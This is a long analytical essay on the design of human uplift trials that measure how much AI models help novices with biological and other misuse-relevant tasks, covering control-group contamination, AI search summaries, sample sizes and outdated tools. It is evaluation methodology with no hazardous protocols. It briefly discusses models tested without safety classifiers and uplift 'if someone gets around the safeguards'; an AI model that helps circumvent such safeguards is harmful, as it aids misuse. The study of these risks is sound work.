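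Pages written by models are the hardest to exclude. Somebody may have copied a forum reply or a laboratory protocol from a chatbot, and usually nothing on the page shows it. Blocking software matches addresses and parts of pages, so it can't remove such text, and even a strictly controlled group reads some of it. This probably matters much less than access to a chatbot, because participants can't ask a page about their own experiment.

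### How often people see a summary

Two measurements from early 2026 give very different figures for how often Google shows an AI summary. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches through Google between 13 March and 21 April and got a summary for 13.7% of them. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded the real searches of American volunteers in January and February, and about 42% triggered a summary.

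Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the type of search. In the data from Xu and colleagues, summaries appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. These figures imply that only about 8% of the trending searches were questions. At the same rates, a person who phrased half of their searches as questions would see summaries for about 37% of all their searches.

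Novices in an uplift trial ask many how-to questions, so 42% is a better guess for them than 13.7%. The rate could be higher on some subjects. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites an audit in which summaries appeared for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy. But Google withholds summaries on topics it considers sensitive or dangerous, and it does not publish its criteria. Someone in a virology trial might get no summary when searching for a pathogen and a full one when asking how to thaw cells. Researchers can only find out which searches produce summaries by running the ones participants are likely to make.

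What an internet-only control group has access to can also change during a trial. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of visits to Wikipedia, notes that Google kept revising its rules for when summaries appear. The control group's tools could therefore change partway through an eight-week trial without announcement.

People mostly accept summaries without checking the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that, over a month, a panel of 900 Americans clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Some of the content is wrong. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 individual claims from summaries and found that 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages and another 7.0% had no support in the text they could retrieve.

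Summaries could therefore help a control group by saving time, or hurt it by misleading people. None of these studies measured whether people did a task better with summaries. In the invented example, summaries raise the control group's success from 10% to 13%, but the real effect could be a different size or even a decrease.

### Where trials drew the line

Hong and colleagues enforced the strictest rules. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases, online courses and textbooks. They could read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote. The researchers also banned chatrooms, messaging apps and email.

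The trial's rules prohibited participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions, and controls from using AI for help. Compliance relied on honesty, because the firewalls covered only the trial's own equipment. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional AI use, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The true number may be higher, since some people won't admit to breaking a rule.

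Zhang and colleagues told controls to search through Google's "Web" tab, which lists ordinary links without a summary. This is free and works on any computer, but participants have to remember to do it. The platform's log of model calls would not show ChatGPT use in another window, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They point out that most participants on the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results, and so had little reason to cheat. They had little financial reason, but a person stuck on a hard question for hours may be tempted anyway.

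Their design also allowed contamination without anyone breaking a rule. Ten participants alternated between conditions, so they could use what they had learned from a model on the next task, when they served as controls. This would raise the control scores and make the measured uplift too small.

Gupta and colleagues gave people without the model a "traditional search engine", which could mean one with AI summaries removed or simply a search engine as opposed to a chatbot. Their definition of uplift compares the model with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, open literature and community forums. AI summaries are publicly available, so this definition gives little reason to remove them, but it doesn't settle which kind of search engine they meant.

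### A web without AI or the web as it is

The case for leaving the summaries in can be set out in four steps:

1. Uplift is the improvement over what people could do without the model under test.
2. Without that model, people would still have today's web.
3. Today's web includes AI summaries.
4. The control group should therefore have AI summaries.

Whether to accept the first step depends on the decision being made. A developer deciding whether to release a model can accept it, because the release changes only whether that model is available. The argument doesn't apply to a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, because that requires a comparison with no AI at all.

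The third step also implies that the control group should have free chatbots, since they are part of today's web and an attacker can use any of them. The trial should then compare the new model with the best public alternative, which most trial designers don't want. A control group that sees Google's AI summaries but may not open ChatGPT represents neither a world without AI nor the present one. A trial can easily end up with such a group if its designers ban chatbots but overlook the summaries on the search page.

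The two baselines are related by simple arithmetic. Let $p_N$ be the success rate on a web without AI, $p_W$ the rate on the web as it is, and $p_T$ the rate with the tested model and its tools. Then

$$\frac{p_T}{p_N} = \frac{p_W}{p_N} \times \frac{p_T}{p_W}.$$

The left side is the total contribution of AI. On the right, the first factor is the contribution of AI already on the web, and the second is the contribution of one more model. In the invented example, the total is 2.4, which is 1.3 from the summaries multiplied by 1.85 from the new model.

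Measuring only the second factor can miss a large total increase. Suppose that six models come out one after another, and each raises success by a fifth compared with the public tools available just before it. The ratio in every trial would be 1.2, but after the sixth release people would succeed almost three times as often as they did at the start ($1.2^6 \approx 2.99$). That would be above the 2.8 limit in Anthropic's rule, although no single trial would have come close to it.

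However, blocking AI in the control group overstates what a developer could achieve by withholding its model, because no real attacker uses a web with AI blocked. In the invented example, comparison with the blocked baseline makes it seem that withholding the model would prevent 14 successes per hundred attempts, but attackers who still had AI summaries would lose only 11.

One argument for blocking AI features in the control group's web search is that it gives a steadier reference over time. Suppose three successive models bring the AI arm's success rate to 24%, 28% and 32%, while better public tools raise an unblocked control group's rate from 10% to 13% and then 17%. The ratios against the unblocked group fall from 2.4 to 2.2 to 1.9, so each model looks less worrying than the last, although more people succeed with each one. Against a control group that stays at 10%, the ratios rise from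 2.4 to 2.8 to 3.2.

A web with AI features blocked changes less than the live one, but it still changes as model-written pages accumulate. Agarwal and Sen found that AI summaries divert visitors from the websites whose material they use, and warn that this could weaken the incentive to produce such material, so ordinary web pages may get worse. Participants also change. People who are used to AI may be out of practice at searching without it, or may refuse to take part, as some of METR's developers did.

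Even so, blocking AI seems better when a threshold refers to earlier tools, as Anthropic's refers to tools from 2023. For a decision about one release, the better comparison is with the best tools already public, including other companies' models. Either way, the trial report has to specify the baseline.

### Should controls be able to ask other people?

The laboratory trial banned posting and messaging, so participants could look up existing information but could not ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice learning without outside help, and an expert friend could have talked a participant through a whole task. Participants with such friends would have had an advantage unrelated to AI.

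Outside a trial, novices ask people for help. They email a former teacher, post a photo of their cells on a forum, or phone a supplier. A chatbot partly replaces this help, since it answers questions about a specific problem at any hour. If the control group can't ask anyone, some of the measured benefit of AI may be help that a person could have given.

If contact with other people raised success from 10% to 15% in the control group, but only from 24% to 26% in the AI arm, whose participants need it less, the ratio of AI-arm success to control success would fall from 2.4 to about 1.7.

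How much this matters depends on the person the trial is meant to represent. Someone planning an attack has good reason not to discuss it, so the ban is realistic for the most sensitive steps, although a chatbot may seem more private than a forum. The ban is much less realistic for steps that look innocent by themselves, such as keeping cells alive, which thousands of students ask about.

As a compromise, both arms could ask questions of a staff member who answers from a fixed script. This would provide some human help without letting anyone's personal contacts affect the result, although a script can't match a good colleague's advice. Zhang and colleagues instead barred the experts in their baseline from consulting models or colleagues. Those scores therefore reflect what the experts know and can look up, and are probably lower than they would be in an ordinary working day.

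### What contamination does to the numbers

Contamination means that people assigned to the control group use AI anyway. Let $c$ be the share of controls who use the same tool-enabled model as the AI arm, and suppose that they benefit from it as much. The control group's success rate becomes

$$p_0' = (1-c)\,p_0 + c\,p_T,$$

and the difference between the arms shrinks to

$$p_T - p_0' = (1-c)(p_T - p_0).$$

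In the invented example, $p_0$ is 10% and $p_T$ is 24%. If 20% of the controls use the model, the control group succeeds 12.8% of the time (8 points from those who follow the rule and 4.8 from those who don't). The ratio of the two groups' success rates falls from 2.4 to 1.9, and the difference falls from 14 points to 11.2.

The number of participants needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so a difference 0.8 times as large needs $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$ times as many people. This slightly understates the increase, because results also vary more from person to person when the control group's success rate is closer to 50%. Allowing for that makes the factor about 1.7. The table uses the full calculation, with the same settings as the laboratory trial (a 90% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level).

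| Controls who use the model | Control success | Ratio | Difference | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.4 | 14 points | about 120 |
| 5% | 10.7% | 2.2 | 13.3 points | about 135 |
| 10% | 11.4% | 2.1 | 12.6 points | about 155 |
| 20% | 12.8% | 1.9 | 11.2 points | about 200 |
| 40% | 15.6% | 1.5 | 8.4 points | about 380 |

The reported contamination in the laboratory trial was too small to matter much. Four of the 76 controls (about 5%) used AI, in at most a quarter of sessions. If the benefit is proportional to use, this is equivalent to about 1% of the controls having full access. A trial done at home, on participants' own computers and with no firewall, could easily have much more contamination, which would put it much further down the table.

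In a misuse trial, this error is dangerous because it makes a harmful model look safer. Researchers who know $c$ can correct the estimate by dividing the observed difference by $1-c$. Here, 11.2 divided by 0.8 gives back 14. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't recover the lost precision. The result will also be wrong if the estimate of $c$ is wrong. For example, researchers who detect only half of the rule-breakers would divide by 0.9 and get 12.4.

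Excluding control participants who used AI from the analysis can introduce a new bias. If the most determined participants are more likely to turn to AI, the remaining controls are weaker than the people in the AI arm, and the estimated uplift is too large. Excluding them is a reasonable check when there are very few of them, as in the laboratory trial.

Permitted AI search summaries can lower the ratio as much as forbidden AI use. A control group that reaches 13% because of summaries produces almost the same ratio as one in which a fifth of the people secretly use the model. The summaries are not a flaw if the researchers meant to compare the model with today's web. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only if they have a record of what the control group used.

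### Hiding summaries with a browser extension

Uplift trials could borrow a method from a field experiment on publishers' web traffic. To find out whether AI summaries reduce visits to other websites, Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that could change Google's results page as it loaded. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States kept it installed for up to two weeks.

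The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google. One group saw the normal page. A second saw it without AI summaries, with the other results moved up so that no gap revealed the change. The third group used AI Mode for every search.

The extension recorded whether Google had produced a summary, including when the summary was hidden, so the researchers could compare the first two groups on only the searches that triggered one. On these searches, people who saw the summary clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if hiding the summary was the only difference between them. The first draft reported a 38% fall in clicks, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%.

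The groups with and without the summaries searched equally often and were equally satisfied with the results, and participants generally did not work out what the experiment had changed. This is encouraging for trials that block the summaries for controls, because controls who feel deprived may give up or cheat. But these were everyday searches, and a novice struggling with a laboratory protocol might miss the summaries more.

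The AI Mode group was much less cooperative. Many members left, and many tried to get around the change with other extensions. Participants earned a bonus for keeping the extension on their own computers, so the researchers had limited control over what else they installed. An uplift trial that supplies the computers can lock the settings, which also deals with second browsers and personal phones during sessions.

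Xu and colleagues found that Google regularly changes the code behind its results, so they programmed their collection tool to look for the "AI Overview" label instead of a fixed place on the page. Such a change could suddenly break an extension that hides summaries, and the control group would start seeing them without anyone noticing. Researchers can guard against this by running a few test searches before each session.

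Logging is useful even if a trial doesn't hide AI summaries. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a ready-made extension for laboratory studies that records searches, clicks, time on each page and any AI summary that appears. With such logs, a trial could report the share of the control group's searches that returned a summary, and use the time spent and the text under the mouse pointer to estimate whether people read it.

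Measuring how much summaries improve success would be much harder. A trial could give summaries to only some of its controls, but detecting a rise from 10% to 13% would take about 1,900 people per group under the settings used above. The click experiment needed far fewer people because each made many searches. In their pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen estimated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks. An uplift trial could also reduce the number of people it needs by giving each person many short tasks, but this isn't possible if the trial consists of a single eight-week task.

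### When the control group has the better search tool

If a trial leaves AI search summaries on, the control group may have a more current AI than the chat-only model in the AI arm. The AI arm can use the same search page, but people who have a chatbot may not use it.

Take a question whose answer changed recently, such as which version of a product a supplier now sells. In another invented example, 70% of people who search get the right answer when summaries are visible, and 50% when they are hidden. Only 30% of people who ask the chat-only model get it right. Suppose that 60% of the AI arm ask only the model and the other 40% search. The result depends on who sees the summaries:

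| Summaries | AI arm | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both arms | 46% | 70% | 0.66 |
| Hidden from both arms | 38% | 50% | 0.76 |
| Hidden from the control only | 46% | 50% | 0.92 |

The uplift is negative in every row because the model draws people away from a better source. Hiding the summaries from both arms cuts the gap from 24 points to 12 but does not remove it, because the model cannot search. The model looks best in the last row only because some people in the AI arm read Google's summaries, and the help they got is counted as the model's. To isolate the model's contribution, a trial therefore needs the same rule for summaries in both arms.

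The first row correctly measures the effect of giving a chat-only model to people who already have AI search, but it isn't evidence that the model is harmless. The same model might be very good at working out why an experiment failed, where a short summary written for a single search would be of little use. If a trial includes both kinds of task, losses on recent facts could cancel gains in troubleshooting, and the average effect could be close to zero.

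Before the trial, researchers can mark the tasks that depend on information newer than the model's training data, then report the results for those tasks separately. If there are many such tasks and the public version of the model can search, a chat-only AI arm is the wrong choice. Blocking AI summaries in the control group's search results would make the result look better without making it more informative about the product.

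## How soon do a trial's tools fall behind public products?

Public AI products change while a trial is running and again before its results come out. Participants in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in summer 2025. Anthropic removed both models from the Claude app in January 2026, a month before the paper appeared.

### When the tools reached ordinary users

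ChatGPT got its first tools on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a gradual release of add-ons that let the model fetch current information, run computations or use other companies' services. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI hosted two of them itself, a web browser and a code interpreter that runs Python programs.

Built-in search spread quickly after launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), ChatGPT search launched on 31 October 2024, opened to all logged-in users on 16 December, and became available without an account on 5 February 2025. The full rollout took 97 days, but it ended almost two years after the first browsing plugin.

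Most of the later dates in the table come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and a September 2025 copy of Anthropic's log, *Release Notes*.

| Date | Product | What arrived, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | ChatGPT | Plugins, including a browser and a code interpreter, for a growing group of users |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT | Built-in search; everyone had it by 5 February 2025 |
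| Around the turn of 2025 | Gemini and ChatGPT | Deep research |
| 26 August 2025 | Claude | An experimental extension that clicks and navigates in the Chrome browser; all paid plans had it by 18 December |
| 12 January 2026 | Claude | Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, for the Max plan; general release on 9 April |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT | Work, an agent that researches and produces finished documents, for most paid plans |
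| 16 September 2026 | Claude | Cowork in every conversation, gradually, for the Pro and Max plans |
| 29 September 2026 | ChatGPT | Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computer, for some Pro and business users |

Programmers had agents earlier than the table suggests. Many of the open-source developers METR studied in late 2025 were already using Claude Code and Codex.

As of November 2026, free ChatGPT users have GPT-6 Luna as their default model. They can search the web, upload a limited number of files, schedule up to three tasks and make some use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to an undated OpenAI notice reposted by devicebase, they will also get the updated deep research. Go, a paid plan, has the same default model. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users get a stronger default model, GPT-6 Sol, and Work, which on some plans can act on websites where the user has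 logged in. Free Claude users can have Claude create documents and presentations in any conversation, but the browser extension and Cowork require a paid plan.

A chat-only trial therefore no longer matches even the free version of ChatGPT. Such trials are also becoming hard to run with public products. Anthropic's September version of Claude lets people ask a quick question or hand over a large task without choosing a mode, so researchers who use it can't assume that participants will only chat.

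The tools available to the public also depend on where a trial takes place. OpenAI launched dots for Pro users in all supported regions except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so Pro users in Boston and London would have had different tools at launch. Since 13 November, according to OpenAI's Filipino release notes (*Mga note ng pag-release*), a dot can also pay for things once the user approves the purchase. Hong and colleagues left acquiring materials out of their trial, so repeating it would miss any uplift from such a feature.

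### From the first session to publication

Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, writes in a post for METR that the trial took four people's dedicated work for over a year. If that work ended with the last session, it began by August 2024, at least two months before ChatGPT had built-in search.

The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Hong and colleagues call these days 28 and 35, counting sessions rather than calendar days, so participants had GPT-5 for 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for only 5.

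The share of sessions with GPT-5 available varied by task. The RNA measurement task opened at session 23, so GPT-5 was available in 12 of its 17 sessions, or about 70%. Anyone who finished the cell culture task in July did so without GPT-5. The results for the five tasks therefore come from somewhat different sets of models, even though the AI arm had the same name throughout.

Another 180 days passed between the last session and publication on 18 February 2026. Four days into that period, Anthropic released its experimental browser extension, which it opened to all paying users before publication. In the same period it released a preview of Cowork and launched Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and, the day before the paper appeared, Sonnet 4.6. The retirements continued after publication. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, exactly a year after the first session, and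 scheduled o3's removal for 26 August.

The other trials' tools also lagged behind public products, to different degrees. Their dates are less precise, so the table lists the public tools that participants lacked instead of an exact delay.

| Trial | Data collected | Published | Missing during the trial | Also public by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | With models from summer 2023 | 2024 | Probably ChatGPT's browser and code interpreter | No major addition |
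| OpenAI | By January 2024 | January 2024 | Browsing and data analysis, which OpenAI switched off | No major addition |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 2025 | October 2025 | File and image upload | The newer models o3 and GPT-5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 2026 | Probably coding agents | Claude's browser extension on all paid plans |
| Hong and colleagues | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | Possibly the models' own search, code execution and deep research | Claude's browser extension on all paid plans; Cowork |
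| Aguirre and colleagues | From September 2025 | 2026 | Coding agents such as Claude Code | Cowork |

OpenAI withheld tools from participants in the first two trials for security reasons, even though some of the public already had them. Publication delay was the main cause of the gap only in the later trials, when companies were adding agents every few months.

Some trials avoid a long delay. METR published its first developer trial in July 2025, about a month after data collection ended. Anthropic ran its Claude 4 trial before releasing the models, so the tested configuration was ahead of the public one. But the Anthropic trial was small and lasted at most two days, whereas Hong and colleagues had to run eight weeks of sessions and check physical samples.

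### Changes during a trial

Even if a trial is published quickly, the product it started with may change before the trial ends. GPT-5.3 Instant, introduced on 3 March 2026, was the default model for free ChatGPT users until OpenAI replaced it in early May. OpenAI changed the default again in early August and early October. The intervals between these four dates were about 63, 93 and 63 days, and the laboratory trial lasted 58 days from first session to last. A trial of that length starting on a random date in this period would have had about an 80% chance of overlapping a change of default.

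OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and again on 24 June without renaming it. A researcher who recorded only the model's name would not know that participants in July were using a different version from those in May.

Companies can also withdraw a model or a tool at short notice. OpenAI announced on 19 March 2026 that it would remove the old version of deep research a week later. It gave users 30 days' notice, about half the length of the laboratory trial, before retiring GPT-4.5. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. A trial using that model would have lost it for almost three weeks.

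OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT but not from its programming interface, which lets developers connect their own software to a model. Researchers who build their own platform can therefore keep using a model for longer, but they have to supply the tools themselves.

### Why rigorous trials miss the release date

Righetti argues that rigorous trials don't fit commercial release schedules, because a developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a trial can take many weeks. He counted four new frontier models during his own trial. Participants were given two of them, and the trial blocked models from companies other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

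The lag between a trial's tools and public products mattered less when models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, because developers could use those quick tests to help rule out serious risk. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so developers need the slower evidence from trials.

Righetti would run trials about twice a year rather than before every release, alongside benchmark tests of each model. Some models would then be on sale for months before anyone tested them with people, which he finds tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten safeguards afterwards. He acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't hold for a release that nobody can reverse. The clearest example is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

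He helped run the trial, and his post advertises jobs at Active Site, so he stands to benefit from more such work. His argument about timing is still sound. Anthropic's Claude 4 trial was finished in time for the release, but it was too small to give a precise result.

If every trial took as long to publish as this one, each result on the proposed schedule would be about six months old when it appeared and about a year old when the next one replaced it. Righetti thinks researchers can now work faster without losing rigour because they learned a lot from the first attempt. He puts the cost at $1.9 million, less than his $2.9 million figure for the LAB-Bench benchmark, and sees a shortage of people who can run trials as the main obstacle. If he is right, a larger budget alone would not bring trials up to date with public products.

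### Newer models, newer tools and practised users

A trial can go out of date when companies release a stronger model or add a tool, or when people get better at using what they have. The evidence for each of these is very different, though researchers often group them together as "AI progress".

The best evidence that a stronger model matters comes from Anthropic's Claude 4 trial, where people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. Both groups had the same tools and were compared with the same control group. The groups were small, and the trial didn't test whether newer models do better, because Anthropic released both models together. A newer model doesn't always look better, since people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors in Anthropic's virology trials than people with the older Opus 4.5, though the conditions differed.

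In the laboratory trial, everyone in the AI arm got GPT-5 on 7 August, after six weeks of practice and partway through different tasks. A later rise in success could be due to the model, the practice or the work already done, so the arrival of GPT-5 can't settle the question either.

Almost all the evidence that a new tool makes a difference comes from models working alone. Search raised one research agent's scores on medical benchmarks by 2 to 15 points, but no misuse trial has compared people using the same model with and without a tool. RAND's agent outperformed people with chatbots, but the comparison was not like-for-like. Tools seem very likely to matter for tasks on a computer, but any estimate of how much they matter for novices is an assumption.

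The evidence is weakest for **practice**, although its effect is often treated as obvious. Righetti suspects that many participants are slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. Hong and colleagues expect novices to improve as they become more familiar with AI, and cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, about double the share in 2023. That figure doesn't measure how well people use it.

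In the trial, participants who had used language models more beforehand did not gain significantly more from them in cell culture (p = 0.12). This was an exploratory test on a single task, and the four-hour course that all participants took may have narrowed the differences. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI arm became less confident that the models were helping them, while the control group became more confident that models would have helped. Practice may have taught the AI arm as much about the models' limits as about how to use them.

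The returning developers in METR's study went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, but their models, agents and experience with both changed in between, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

### Longer tasks don't imply a given uplift

METR's time horizon, a common measure of the pace of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which the laboratory participants had from August. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 13 days before the trial's paper came out, it was about 12 hours, more than three times as long. These figures are approximate, partly because a METR correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

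METR tests models alone, mostly on software tasks. The effect on people depends on how much of their task a model with a longer time horizon can take over, so tripling the horizon won't necessarily triple the uplift.

In an invented example, a task has a design stage on a computer and a practical stage at a bench. In the control group, 40% of people get the design right and 25% of those then succeed at the bench, so 10% succeed overall. A model that raises the share who get the design right to 80% doubles overall success to 20%. A much stronger model that raises that share to 95% brings overall success to only about 24%. Overall success could not exceed 25%, or 2.5 times the control group's rate, unless the AI also improved the bench work.

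The opposite can happen when the whole task takes place on a computer and requires a long, unbroken chain of steps. A model that usually fails halfway through gives little help, but a slightly better one may finish the task, so uplift could jump from almost nothing to a very large value over a few months. A longer horizon is therefore a good reason to doubt that an old trial's results still apply to current products, but it can't be used to calculate the results of a new trial.

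### What an old result still supports

An old trial still shows what the tools of its time could do, and its control group's results may stay useful the longest. Before the laboratory trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Righetti reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. This was reasonable for mid-2025, but by the time the paper appeared, the public had newer models and agents.

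A later trial can use these figures as a baseline only if it uses similar people and the same definition of success. Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold after the sessions ended, but before they knew which samples came from which arm. A new trial that used the original threshold would make its participants look worse even if they performed equally well.

A finding of high uplift is more likely to hold for newer tools than a finding of low uplift. Suppose a trial puts the uplift ratio between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. If a newer configuration helps people at least as much as the old one, and the control group hasn't changed, $L$ is still a valid lower limit, but $U$ is no longer a reliable upper limit because the newer configuration may help far more.

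For a typical task of this kind, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio between 0.74 and 2.62. The upper figure was reassuring about mid-2025 models, but newer models could exceed it. The lower figure still holds under these assumptions, but it is below 1, so it doesn't show any uplift. Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio between 2.63 and 6.87. Even the lower limit of that range is a clear gain on those computer-based tasks, and stronger tools should not remove it.

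A newer model can be less helpful than an older one, as the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest. But safeguards and changes to the web available to the control group are bigger reasons to doubt that an old positive result still holds.

Safeguards can reduce uplift even as models improve. The AI arm in the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so any benefit could be larger than a customer would get from the same models with their filters on. In the Amazon study, added safeguards brought the model back below every threshold. An old positive result is still evidence of what the model can do if someone gets around the safeguards, but not of what the product does with them in place.

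Improvements to the public web also lower the ratio of the AI arm's accuracy to the control group's, even if the AI arm does just as well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the AI arm's accuracy was 17% and the control group's was about 5%, a ratio of 3.4. If better search tools had raised the control group's accuracy to 8%, the ratio would have fallen to 2.1.

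## Which trial designs cope with changing tools?

Researchers can compare several tool configurations within one trial to measure what the tools add, or test new configurations as they appear to keep the evidence current. Most trials so far have been too small to do either well.

### Adding a chat-only arm

A trial with an internet-only arm, a chat-only arm and a tool-enabled arm measures the chat-only effect, the tool-enabled effect and the effect of the tools themselves. All three come from the same kind of people doing the same task on the same web. The cost is the number of participants. To tell apart two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each arm needs roughly

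$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. The two $z$ values set how often the trial may be wrong. For a two-sided 5% test (which looks for a difference in either direction) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), they are 1.96 and 0.84, and their sum squared is about 7.85. The square bracket measures how much results vary from person to person.

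In the invented example, 10% of people succeed with the internet, 16% with a chat-only model and 24% with tools. Comparing tools with the internet requires $7.85 \times (0.09 + 0.1824) / 0.14^2 \approx 109$ people per arm. The earlier contamination table gave about 120 because it used the laboratory trial's settings. The last column uses the stricter 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

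| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm, 5% test | People per arm, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-enabled against internet | 24% and 10% | 109 | 185 |
| Tool-enabled against chat-only | 24% and 16% | 388 | 659 |
| Chat-only against internet | 16% and 10% | 489 | 830 |

A trial with three equal arms therefore needs 388 people per arm, or over 1,100 in total, to isolate the effect of the tools. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants. Even with 388 people per arm, a trial would have only about a 70% chance of detecting the chat-only effect. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had 110 participants in total, about enough for one arm of the comparison that needs the fewest people.

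The internet-only arm could be smaller, since it isn't part of the tools comparison. With 100 people in that arm and 388 in each AI arm, the total falls to 876, and the tool-enabled effect is still easy to detect. But the chance of detecting the chat-only effect drops to about 40%, so this design only makes sense if nobody needs that result.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a three-arm version with 1,164 people would cost over $14 million. The true cost would probably be lower, because designing and piloting the tasks costs about the same for any number of people.

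### Switching tools on and off

A factorial design switches each tool on or off independently. With web search and code execution, this gives four groups: neither tool, search only, code execution only, and both. All four groups have the model and a browser.

Suppose search and code execution each add 4 percentage points, so that success rates are 16% with neither, 20% with either one and 24% with both. If half the participants have search and, independently, half have code execution, every participant contributes to both estimates. Detecting the two effects then takes about 3,100 people, while a trial with separate chat-only, search and code-execution arms would need about 4,300.

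This saving depends on the tools' effects adding up, and they may not. A model that can look up a program's documentation probably writes better code. If the two tools together raised success to 28%, detecting the extra 4 points would take about 13,000 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the rule that testing such an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect. The same problem arises when researchers test whether tools help a new model more than an old one, because that is also an interaction.

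Randomizing tool access by task instead of by person requires far fewer participants. Suppose each participant does ten short tasks, with tools on for five chosen at random, and one person's results on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3. About 55 people then give as much information about the tools as the 776 in two separate arms. This assumes that the tools help everyone equally and that nobody learns a method on one task and uses it on the next, so a real trial would need more people. The design also can't be used for a single task that lasts eight weeks.

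### Planning without AI, then with it

In a crossover design, the same people work under more than one condition, so differences in skill between people matter less. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues estimated generative uplift, the help in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing plans from the group that had the model from the start with first-day plans from the control-only and crossover groups. Neither of those two groups had the model on the first day. They estimated revisionist uplift, the help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

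The revisionist estimate may include improvement that the model didn't cause. The control-only group did not return on the second day, so nobody revised a plan without the model. People may improve a plan by spending four more hours on it, even without AI. Bringing the control group back to revise with the internet alone would fix this, but would take another day of their time.

A similar design could isolate the effect of tools by having people finish a task with a chat-only model and then revise their work with tools. If 8 in every 100 people went from failure to success and none went from success to failure, about 96 people would be enough to detect the change. If 12 in 100 improved and 4 got worse, it would take about 195. Adding a group that revises without tools would require more people, but the total could still be well below 776.

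Medical researchers often run crossover trials in both orders, with a gap for the first drug to wear off. Uplift trials can't do this, because participants can't forget a model's answer once they have seen it. The order has to run from less help to more, so practice and tiredness affect only the later condition.

### A fixed version or the latest one

A trial can pin one version, so the model and its tools stay the same throughout, or give participants rolling access to new models and features as they come out.

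Pinning the model's name isn't enough, because a provider can still change the hidden instructions, safety filters or tools. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who found that the public models could run code and install Python packages when the design work began. Later, the same model refused many more requests, and the researchers could no longer access the earlier version.

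If everyone in the AI arm gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group stays valid, but the trial now measures the effect of access to a changing system over a particular period. If only some participants have the update and the researchers don't know which ones, the result can't be interpreted even that way. Neither problem is likely in a two-hour trial, but a trial lasting several months will probably have both.

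Results from a pinned version may be out of date by publication, and researchers need the provider's help to pin one. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, supply identifiers for the whole configuration, and give secure access to older versions.

Researchers who choose rolling access can learn more from an update by randomising when each participant receives it. If Hong and colleagues had given GPT-5 to only half of the AI arm, they could have separated the model's effect from the effect of practice. But with about 38 people in each half, the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as a rise in success from 24% to 54%.

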